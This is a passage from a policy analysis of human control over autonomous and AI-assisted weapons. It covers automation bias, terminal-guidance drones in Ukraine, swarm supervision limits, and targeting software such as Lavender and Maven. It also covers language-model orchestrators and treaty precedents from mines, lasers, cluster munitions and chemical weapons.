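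The findings fit most easily with the view that control should vary, because its supporters already treat supervision as one of several means of control. They can rely on people less for spotting rare errors and more for choosing the target profile, area and time limit, which doesn't require hours of watching. But they also have to stop assuming that supervision makes up for loose limits, since a munition that searches for 40 minutes already exceeds the roughly half an hour for which Bainbridge says people can monitor effectively.

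### What keeps people alert

The May 2025 draft in Geneva called for measures to reduce automation bias, and psychologists have tested several. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events the machine did not flag. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers made pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. The experiment gives little reason to think that the threat of a reprimand would keep a Patriot crew alert.

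Making people think for themselves before they accept an answer looks more promising. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. For instance, an operator could record an identification before seeing the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order matters. Independent checking also takes time and effort. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

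Designers can also display how uncertain the machine is. People respond to information about an adviser's reliability. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. But the advice was wrong equally often in both cases, so the label made the cadets more trusting without making them more accurate. A display of uncertainty is useful only if the machine makes more errors when it shows low confidence, and an enemy's disguise may cause errors even when it shows high confidence.

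Practice addresses the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the system by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Hawley similarly wants crews to work through difficult cases until they know when to trust the system.

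An army could also insert known errors into a crew's routine work, with no live weapon connected, and tell the crew afterwards which ones they caught. In search experiments, people missed fewer rare targets when such test items were added, though the improvement was mostly for the kinds of target inserted. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so crews would need to know that some of the errors were tests. The tests would also measure what share of errors the crew catches, which an army needs to know if it counts supervision as a safeguard.

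## What the human does in four new kinds of human-machine interaction

In most of this research, supervisors watched one machine do one job. Armed forces have since divided the work between humans and machines in other ways. A pilot may pick a target and let the drone finish the attack. One person may supervise dozens of weapons, and another may approve targets that software proposes. In the newest experiments, a commander states a goal in ordinary language and software plans how to reach it.

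| | The person decides | The machine decides | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Which object to attack | How to steer into it | The attack, while the radio link lasts |
| One supervisor, many weapons | The mission, the area and perhaps the targets | Which weapon does what, and when | The whole group, and a few single attacks |
| Target proposals | Whether to approve each target | Which people or places to propose | A strike, until the weapon is on its way |
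| Orders in plain language | The goal and its limits | The plan for reaching it | The plan before it starts, and later only what the display reveals |

### A drone that finishes the attack by itself

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually until it hits the target and explodes. It needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In April, DroneXL (2026) cited a New York Times estimate that Russian jamming makes about 90 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack even if it loses the link. The pilot marks an object on the screen while the video still works, and software on the drone then keeps the object in view and steers into it.

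The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent against warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where Ukrainian soldiers thought a Russian drone team was hiding. A pilot called Lipa then tried a Bumblebee, a drone made by a company backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

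Two people chose the target and the moment, and the software controlled only heading and speed. Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases worked the same way, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. People chose the targets for 117 drones, and a drone that had locked on could strike even after losing contact.

The technique is now common. The New York Times reports that one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, although drones under full human control were still far more numerous. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that fly much further. The Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the same company as the Bumblebee, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A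 defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months, most of them with AI guidance.

After the drone locks onto a target, the pilot can call off the attack only while the link to the drone works. In a trial that the New York Times watched, a test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car, took his hands off the controls, and twice took control back just before the drone reached the windscreen. He could do this because nobody was jamming the link. Terminal guidance is meant for attacks where the link is jammed, and in those the pilot cannot stop the drone after the lock.

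For now, that usually matters little, because the drone flies without an operator's control so briefly. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian analyses of wreckage and on open sources, puts the Hornet's lock-on distance at 300 to 500 metres and its diving speed at up to 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the last leg takes 5 to 9 seconds. Even with a perfect link, few people could notice a child near the target and react in time.

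The distance is growing, however. NORDA's early modules could steer a drone through its last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 they managed 2,000. At 100 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the unsupervised leg from 14 seconds to 72. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which set off to find the car. The Kyiv Independent says this could extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more, which is at least an hour's flight at the same speed. In the test, rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. A person still chose the car, but children may have got into it during an hour's flight. This resembles the case of the munition that searches farmland for 40 minutes, and the same demands for a recall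 link or a shorter flight apply.

### What the hit rates measure

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, says that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose module costs about $70, reports that in preliminary results from one brigade the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. A sales pamphlet quoted by DroneXL in January 2026 claims direct hits for over 70 per cent of Bumblebee drones. Russia claimed 77.7 per cent for its Lancet munition by mid-2024, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. The highest recent figure, up to 95 per cent, is for AI-assisted drones that intercept other drones. It comes from *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August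 2026 article by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

Most of these numbers come from people who make or use the weapons, and the improvement from software depends on the pilot it is compared with. An unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50 per cent in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If software achieves 80 per cent, its hit rate is 1.6 times that of a pilot who hits half the time and eight times that of one who hits a tenth of the time. A drone commander called Michael said in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) that a skilled pilot with good equipment can also reach 80 per cent, and that his unit's tests of AI targeting had been inconclusive. Another pilot told Euromaidan Press that the software handled moving vehicles badly. Those complaints are from 2025, and the technology has since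 improved. Independent counts exist, such as the 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 that RSIS (2026) attributes to analysts' assessments, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of drones launched.

All these rates measure whether a drone reaches the object its pilot picked, not whether the pilot picked lawfully. If a pilot mistakes a baker's van for an army lorry, better guidance makes it more likely that the baker dies. The software cannot correct the mistake. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian.

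Terminal guidance can still protect bystanders in another way, by reducing the number of drones launched. CSIS reports that crews using it need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That means fewer drones that lose their link and fall with their explosives in the wrong place. Larger craft can stray too. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, mentions a Ukrainian sea drone that exploded in a Romanian port after electronic warfare pushed it off course.

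### Keeping the pilot's choice

In terminal guidance, the drone should be allowed to attack only the object a person marked, and only while that person's view of the scene is still reasonably accurate. US policy already treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. It is harder to decide what should happen when the drone loses sight of that target.

Simple tracking systems follow a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a line of trees can break the lock. The Fourth Law's newer software recognises the object itself and finds it again after losing sight of it, so it is better at staying with the right lorry. But if two similar lorries drive under the trees and one comes out, the software may be choosing a target without anyone having intended it to. Shumlianskyi reports cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and infers that soldiers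 may be on its list of priorities. It is unclear from the account whether the software or an operator made the switch. A sensible limit would let a drone reacquire its target within a few seconds and a few metres, and otherwise make it abort. The Hornet already has a programmable self-destruct mode.

The person also does less to choose the target. Lipa and his navigator studied a building, whereas a Hornet's software finds vehicles by itself and shows the operator what types it has detected. NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) describes an operator giving a "confirm" command and putting a cursor on a vehicle, after which the drone does the rest. Older, scarcer drones of similar range needed days of planning and target verification before each launch. The Hornet crew launched one drone after another from five in the morning, on what NV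 calls "free hunt" patrols along supply roads. Russians have painted vehicles in black and white stripes to confuse the software, apparently without much success. A quick confirmation may be enough on a road that only the Russian army uses, but if civilians share the road, the crew would need the planning and verification time that the older drones required.

Removing the cursor would turn these drones into fully autonomous weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, claims that Ukraine did this about two years earlier near Bakhmut, according to UNITED24 Media. He said ten quadcopters flew to a programmed area with no video or control link, and "everything it sees will be killed". By his account, which is the only public evidence, crews who flew over afterwards found that the drones had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous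 operation and requires people to verify targets. The Bumblebee's maker says it does not support fully autonomous target selection, according to a source close to the company in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Russia has some designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), and on 2 December it attacked Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance.

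Jamming is the usual reason for accepting less control, but an army can sometimes keep control despite it. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and cannot be jammed. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). A cable limits how far a drone can fly, so it cannot replace terminal guidance on a Hornet. At short range, though, an army that says enemy jamming forced it to give up the link should have to explain why a cable would not have worked.

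### One person and many weapons

Computer scientists estimate how many robots a person can run with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before it can be left again. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

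If a vehicle can fly unattended for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, one operator can handle (300 + 30) ÷ 30 = 11 vehicles. The operator deals with each of the other ten in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This is an upper limit, because 11 vehicles at 30 seconds each fill the whole 330-second cycle, leaving the operator no time to rest or deal with problems. The formula also assumes that the operator can switch instantly between vehicles. If the operator needs another 30 seconds to work out what is happening around each one, interaction time doubles and fan-out falls to 6.

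Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who cope with 10 or 11 aircraft but struggle with 17. They suggested that performance declines when a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should supervise 7 vehicles instead of 11.

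More autonomy raises these numbers by lengthening neglect time, and letting one person command a group raises them further. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, explored this in a programme called OFFSET, which sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots into mock towns. The operator gives a group an instruction, such as to surround a building, and software assigns the vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that one team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, and ended up with a fleet of 183 (139 aircraft and 44 ground robots). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team used the programme's second-to-last field experiment to test whether one operator could command more than 150.

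Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the overall workload of the first team's commander from five components in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The commander often crossed the threshold for overload but still completed the missions, and the researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots. This looks like an enormous saving in people compared with the rule that SIPRI cites, under which twenty munitions need a crew of 41.

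But the two figures come from different jobs. The OFFSET commander had to move a swarm through a town and find things, which is a different task from deciding whether to kill someone. The robots also had help recognising what they found. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface from the programme in which robots read printed tags on objects to learn whether each one stood for a medic, a civilian or a building. In a real town, telling these apart is the hardest part of the job. Frequent overload is tolerable when the worst result is a broken robot, but an overloaded supervisor of armed drones may fail to review an attack that needed closer checking.

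For weapons, counting judgements makes more sense than counting vehicles. Suppose a person needs 2 minutes to examine a possible target and should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. That allows 42 minutes of examination an hour, or 21 targets. If each of 100 drones finds one possible target an hour, the swarm needs five people to judge them, however easy it is to fly. Targets also tend to turn up together. If ten appear in the same minute and one person examines them all, the last decision comes after 20 minutes, by which time a lorry may have driven off or civilians may have arrived.

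Swarms used in combat are still small enough to avoid most of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. A crew can supervise a swarm of that size much as it would a single weapon. The New York Times describes similar software that links drones into tightly sequenced attacks.

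For larger swarms, the rules must limit how many attacks can happen at once. Any number of drones could search, but no more could have permission to strike at one time than the available people can examine, and the rest would hold their fire. A supervisor of a hundred drones can in practice stop only the whole swarm or one group. This helps when something has plainly gone wrong, but a person who doubts one target in thirty is unlikely to halt the whole operation, so the interface must also let the supervisor pause a single attack. In missile defence, where waiting is dangerous and few civilians are nearby, people could set tight limits on targets and area beforehand and let the swarm fire within them, as they do with a ship's gun.

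### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system usually falls outside the 2026 characterisation of an autonomous weapon because a person must approve each target before a pilot or gunner strikes it. But the software may already have performed the most important step, selecting one person or building out of thousands. If the person approves every target the software suggests, the result for the people attacked is the same as if the machine had fired.

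Israel's Lavender is the best-known example. Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The system used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. After staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining why each person was on them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly making sure that it was a man. Those wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

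The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what analysts did in practice, which outsiders cannot check.

If the officers' account is right, their approval did little to catch errors. Checking only that a target was a man would catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but would miss every policeman or male cousin marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the sample's 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Automation bias does not fully explain the approvals, because the army knew the error rate and officers were following a policy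 that accepted it for killing people, often at home with their families.

The United States uses Maven, a system supplied by Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff match them to weapons. It handles sites and equipment as well as people, and covers more of the process from detection to strike than Lavender did. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

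That is one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not show that people checked carelessly. Many officers work in parallel, and armed forces prepare target lists long before a war. If someone spent half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. The worry is that armies buy such software to need fewer people. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), reports that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven did targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. A war against Iran would have a larger staff than one corps, but a cell of 20 would have had to spend all its time on those checks.

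One American strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

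The suggested causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer looking at the same file would have approved the strike too. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 went wrong in much this way, with no AI involved. A recent picture of the site, from a source that the target file had not drawn on, would have helped. If somebody did give a warning, that person had noticed the problem but had no effective way to stop the attack. If staff trusted the software too much, they needed more time, better training or fewer targets. All three may be true at once, since an army in a hurry is less likely to order new pictures or follow up a warning. Whether AI caused the deaths at Minab remains uncertain until the Pentagon publishes its findings, but the strike is good evidence that human approval at the end of the process does not prevent such a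 mistake.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He says everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and the AI is right, but nothing changes when the operator disagrees and turns out to be right. The second claim seems too strong, because an operator who rightly refuses a strike has saved somebody's life. But there is rarely proof that the refusal was right, whereas a refusal that lets an enemy launcher escape may get a comrade killed, so officers will learn to approve strikes.

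A rule for these systems should therefore set standards for the quality of the approval. The approver needs evidence that the software did not supply, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse without having to prove the machine wrong. The intelligence on each target should have an expiry date, after which someone must review it again before a strike. An army could also record how many proposals its officers reject. If software is wrong about one target in ten and officers refuse one in a thousand, their approval is no safeguard. A treaty clause like the one on "nominal human input" in the July 2024 draft would cover only systems in which approval has become a formality. It would not cover human checks that are merely rushed, or most of the targeting software that armies now use.

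### Orders in plain language

Commanders may soon not have to look at individual targets. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a $100 million prize contest for software it calls an orchestrator, which would let commanders direct groups of unmanned vehicles by saying in ordinary language what they want to achieve, in what order and within what limits. The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same month set up Agent Network, a project to use AI agents in managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be leading combat decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

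In such a system, a language model turns speech or text into a list of tasks, with places, times and restrictions. Planning software then assigns vehicles to the tasks and works out routes. The commander may see the plan, change it and approve it. The vehicles then carry it out, and the software revises it as conditions change. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory tried the early steps in *COA-GPT* (2024). They gave a language model a mission and a description of the terrain and forces in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model produced plans within seconds, and people could ask for changes in ordinary words.

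The person decides the goal and the limits, and the machine decides nearly everything else, including which targets the goal requires. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's part in one entry for the Pentagon's contest would be to convert commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and not to operate the drones or choose targets. But translating an order into tasks can settle much of the targeting. If a commander says "stop anything reaching the bridge", whoever or whatever translates the order has to decide whether it means blocking the road, firing on military lorries, or destroying every vehicle that approaches, including an ambulance.

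People misread orders too. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered his cavalry to prevent the enemy from carrying away the guns. He was on high ground and meant captured guns on nearby hills. The cavalry commanders, down in the valley, could see only the Russian guns at the far end and sent the Light Brigade straight at them. A good subordinate would have asked which guns. Software can ask too, but only if it recognises that the order is ambiguous, and a commander under fire may not want to answer questions. The larger difference is speed. The Light Brigade's officers had several minutes to argue about the order. A planner connected to a hundred drones could act on a misread order in seconds, and every drone would make the same mistake.

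Language models are now very good at understanding instructions, so misreadings may be rare. But even at an error rate of 1 per cent, a headquarters that gives 20 orders a day would have one misread about every five days. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a drone watching the wrong crossroads. By the 3/*n* rule, a test of 300 realistic orders without a misreading would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The test would have to include the clipped, half-finished sentences that people use in battle, and count separately the misreadings that endanger civilians.

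Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, would let a person give commands without even speaking. Defense One reported in 2018 that a paralysed man with a brain implant had steered several simulated aircraft at once in DARPA-funded research. In 2025, Matthew Willsey and colleagues described in Nature Medicine a man with an implant who flew a virtual quadcopter through an obstacle course. Neither test involved weapons or real combat, and there is no public evidence that any armed force directs attacks in this way. Such an interface might save a second or two on a command, but the user would still need to know what was at the target. It could also make it harder to tell a passing impulse from a decision, so a weapon controlled this way would need a separate act of confirmation.

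For spoken and written orders, armies could borrow the read-back that pilots and air traffic controllers use. Before any vehicle moves, the software would list the planned target types, area, start and end times, maximum number of strikes and expected civilian harm, and the commander would approve or correct them. This works only if the software draws the list from the plan that the vehicles will carry out. If the language model merely rephrases the order, the commander may hear an accurate summary of it while the drones follow a different plan. A short list in a fixed format is also better than several pages of fluent explanation, which a tired officer will skim. Separate, simpler software on each vehicle should enforce the approved limits, so that a mistake by the planning software cannot send a drone outside them.

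Plans also change after approval. If the lorries do not come down the expected road, the software may change the plan to search another road, which runs through a village. The commander approved the goal of stopping the lorries, so the software could treat the new search as part of the same mission. The group in Geneva dropped its clause against unauthorised changes of mission, so a commander who wants to keep control will have to put such a limit in the order. The software will then have to stop and get the commander's approval before it sends anything into the village.

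## Whether a treaty can fix the required degree of control in advance

Unlike a limit in a commander's order, which has to work for one mission, a treaty limit may have to work for decades and apply to weapons that nobody has designed yet. The treaty's drafters could require human control in four main ways. They could set a number, such as a maximum search time of ten minutes for a munition that searches for radars. They could set a general standard, such as requiring that users be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. They could prohibit a class of weapons, such as those that target people. Or they could require a person to choose every target unless states have agreed on an exemption, which they would review periodically.

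States have written several of these kinds of rules for mines, lasers and cluster munitions. The history of those rules gives some evidence of how well each kind lasts as technology changes, and how easily outsiders can check whether armies comply.

### A number for scattered mines

The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

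Engineers can test whether mines destroy themselves reliably. If they test about 30 and all destroy themselves on time, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. Showing in the same way that fewer than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days takes about 3,000 mines, but mines are cheap and the test is mostly waiting. The results also apply fairly well in other places, because a timer works the same way whether or not civilians are nearby. A target-recognition system's results depend on the traffic, the weather and the enemy's attempts to deceive it, so meeting a single permitted error rate in a test would be a much weaker guide to how an autonomous weapon would perform elsewhere.

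A year after states agreed on these numbers, most of them banned anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. The numbers then mattered mainly to countries that had joined the protocol but not the ban, such as the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the ban because they feared Russia. They are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so its numbers again limit the mines they may scatter.

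The numerical limits address only the danger the drafters had in mind, mines that outlast the fighting. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that Russia was using the POM-3 mine in Ukraine. This scattered mine detects footsteps with a seismic sensor and can destroy itself within a day. If its timer is reliable, it meets the limits easily, although it automates more of the sensing and deciding than the mines of 1996 did. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether mines meet the limits, because the protocol provides for yearly reports by governments but not inspections.

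A numerical limit on how an autonomous weapon is used would have similar gaps. Suppose a treaty allowed searches of up to ten minutes. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip of ground 500 metres wide covers about 8 square kilometres in that time. One that flies at 400 kilometres an hour covers about 33 in the same time, so the commander would know much less about what it might hit. Limiting the area each munition may search would solve that problem, but an army could launch a hundred munitions, each over a different area. Drafters could then cap the total area, but they can close only the gaps they have thought of. The weapon's log would record how long it searched, but normally only the army that fired it has the log.

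### A standard for anti-vehicle mines

The same protocol uses a looser standard for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They must have an effective way of destroying or neutralising themselves, and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". No new kind of mine has made this wording obsolete, but it is hard to tell whether a government is complying, since it can say that a better mechanism would cost too much.

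The parties have also failed to make the standard stricter. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, an Austrian delegate regretted that they had not agreed on a new protocol for these mines "after five years of intensive work", according to the United Nations record. In 2021 they were "again unable to agree on concrete actions", as the ICRC put it. This should worry anyone who would accept a vague standard for autonomous weapons now in the hope of making it precise later. The text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 asks for appropriate limits on targets, duration and area, and for a means of deactivation where feasible, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That text is much closer to the rule for anti-vehicle mines than to the one for anti-personnel mines.

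In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that a vague standard helps states to agree and leaves room for unforeseen technology. But Crootof also argued that the standard needs a minimum requirement, based on existing humanitarian law, so that no interpretation of "meaningful human control" weakens the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

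Crootof's floor would prevent a government from citing an operator's control as a defence. Suppose an operator watches a munition dive at a radar, sees a crowded bus beside it, and decides not to cancel the attack. The operator is fully in control, but the attack may still be disproportionate.

The floor does not rule out a control rule that bans the weapon that spares the most civilians, because the duty of precaution covers only the choice among permitted weapons. The floor is harder to apply in this case, though, because the ban itself might reduce civilian protection.

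The minimum control that existing law requires can rise without a treaty amendment. The law requires all feasible precautions, and if recall links become cheap and hard to jam, it becomes feasible to call off more attacks. But states disagree about what the minimum is. In September, Israel and the United States gave incompatible accounts of whether existing law requires users to foresee a weapon's effects. If existing law is sufficient, as Russia holds, a separate control standard would add nothing.

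### A ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other functions. It does not ban lasers that blind someone by accident while measuring a distance or damaging a sensor, though armies must take feasible precautions to prevent this. The drafters defined the banned weapons by their purpose, not by their power or wavelength.

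That choice has helped the ban last. Armies now use lasers that briefly dazzle drivers at checkpoints and much stronger ones that burn through drones, but neither has made the definition obsolete. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. According to 日本時事新聞, the protocol had 111 parties in May 2026. The ICRC (2026) cites the protocol as evidence that early action works, and warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed the weapons widely.

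The ban on blinding lasers may also have succeeded because armies did not much want them. Many governments badly want autonomous weapons, because jamming and fast attacks make it hard to fight without them. It is also too late to ban some kinds early, such as drones that finish an attack after a pilot has marked the target. Weapons that find and attack people entirely on their own still seem to be rare, so the laser ban is a better precedent for the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people than for a rule on all autonomous weapons.

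Compliance would be harder to check than it is with the ban on blinding lasers. Doctors can often recognise a laser injury to the eye, so a victim is evidence of a possible violation. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one that a pilot steered. A software update could also enable a drone that recognises lorries to recognise people, without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

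Varella wonders whether states will risk a treaty that covers only some autonomous weapons, and writes that they refused partial treaties on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The record is more mixed, since the mine ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines and the cluster munitions treaty has a list of exemptions.

### Exemptions for some cluster munitions

Cluster munitions release many small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them, but the ban does not cover weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself.

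None of the criteria is a failure rate, although some governments wanted one. The evidence against failure rates came partly from the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism. Its supporters said that fewer than 1 per cent failed in tests. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, researchers working with the charity Norwegian People's Aid examined the ground and estimated that about 10 per cent had failed. The drafters instead chose criteria that an expert can check by taking a weapon apart and reading its design documents.

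The treaty thus treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, both artillery shells, meet the criteria. Each releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at an armoured vehicle if their sensors detect one. The American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon works in a similar way but would not qualify, because it carries 40 small warheads. The treaty sets no accuracy standard for the sensors and does not require anyone to supervise them. Its criteria would be a poor model for a rule on human control, since a weapon could meet all five and still attack a civilian vehicle that its sensors mistook for a tank.

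New technology has made the definition less complete. A hundred drones with one warhead each can attack a wide area much as a cluster munition does, but they fall outside the treaty because no container releases them. Countries that never joined have been a larger problem for the treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania withdrew from the treaty in March 2025.

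### A strict default that states can review

No weapons treaty works quite like Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, under which a person chooses the target unless states have agreed to an exemption, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly combines a fixed rule with a list that can change. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. An annex lists the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, and the parties can change the annex more easily than the main text. In 2019, a year after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the parties added Novichoks to the list. The ban already covered these agents, so the parties did not have to renegotiate it.

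A treaty on autonomous weapons could require a human decision in its main text and list exemptions in an annex, such as one for ship guns that fire only at fast incoming missiles. Each exemption could include the evidence for it and expire after five years unless the parties renewed it. This would give a government that wanted an exemption a reason to show other governments its test results, which a numerical limit, a standard or a ban would not.

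The voting rule would matter as much as the text. If any party can block a change, the default applies whenever the parties disagree. Under a strict default, a state could block an exemption for a rival's ship gun even if the gun endangered no civilians. Under a loose default, a state that owned a dangerous weapon could block restrictions on it. Loose rules have tended to stay loose, as with anti-vehicle mines. A two-thirds majority vote would avoid both problems, but the large military powers would probably not join a treaty that let other states vote on their weapons. Drafters could reduce the difficulty by writing the least controversial exemptions into the treaty from the start.

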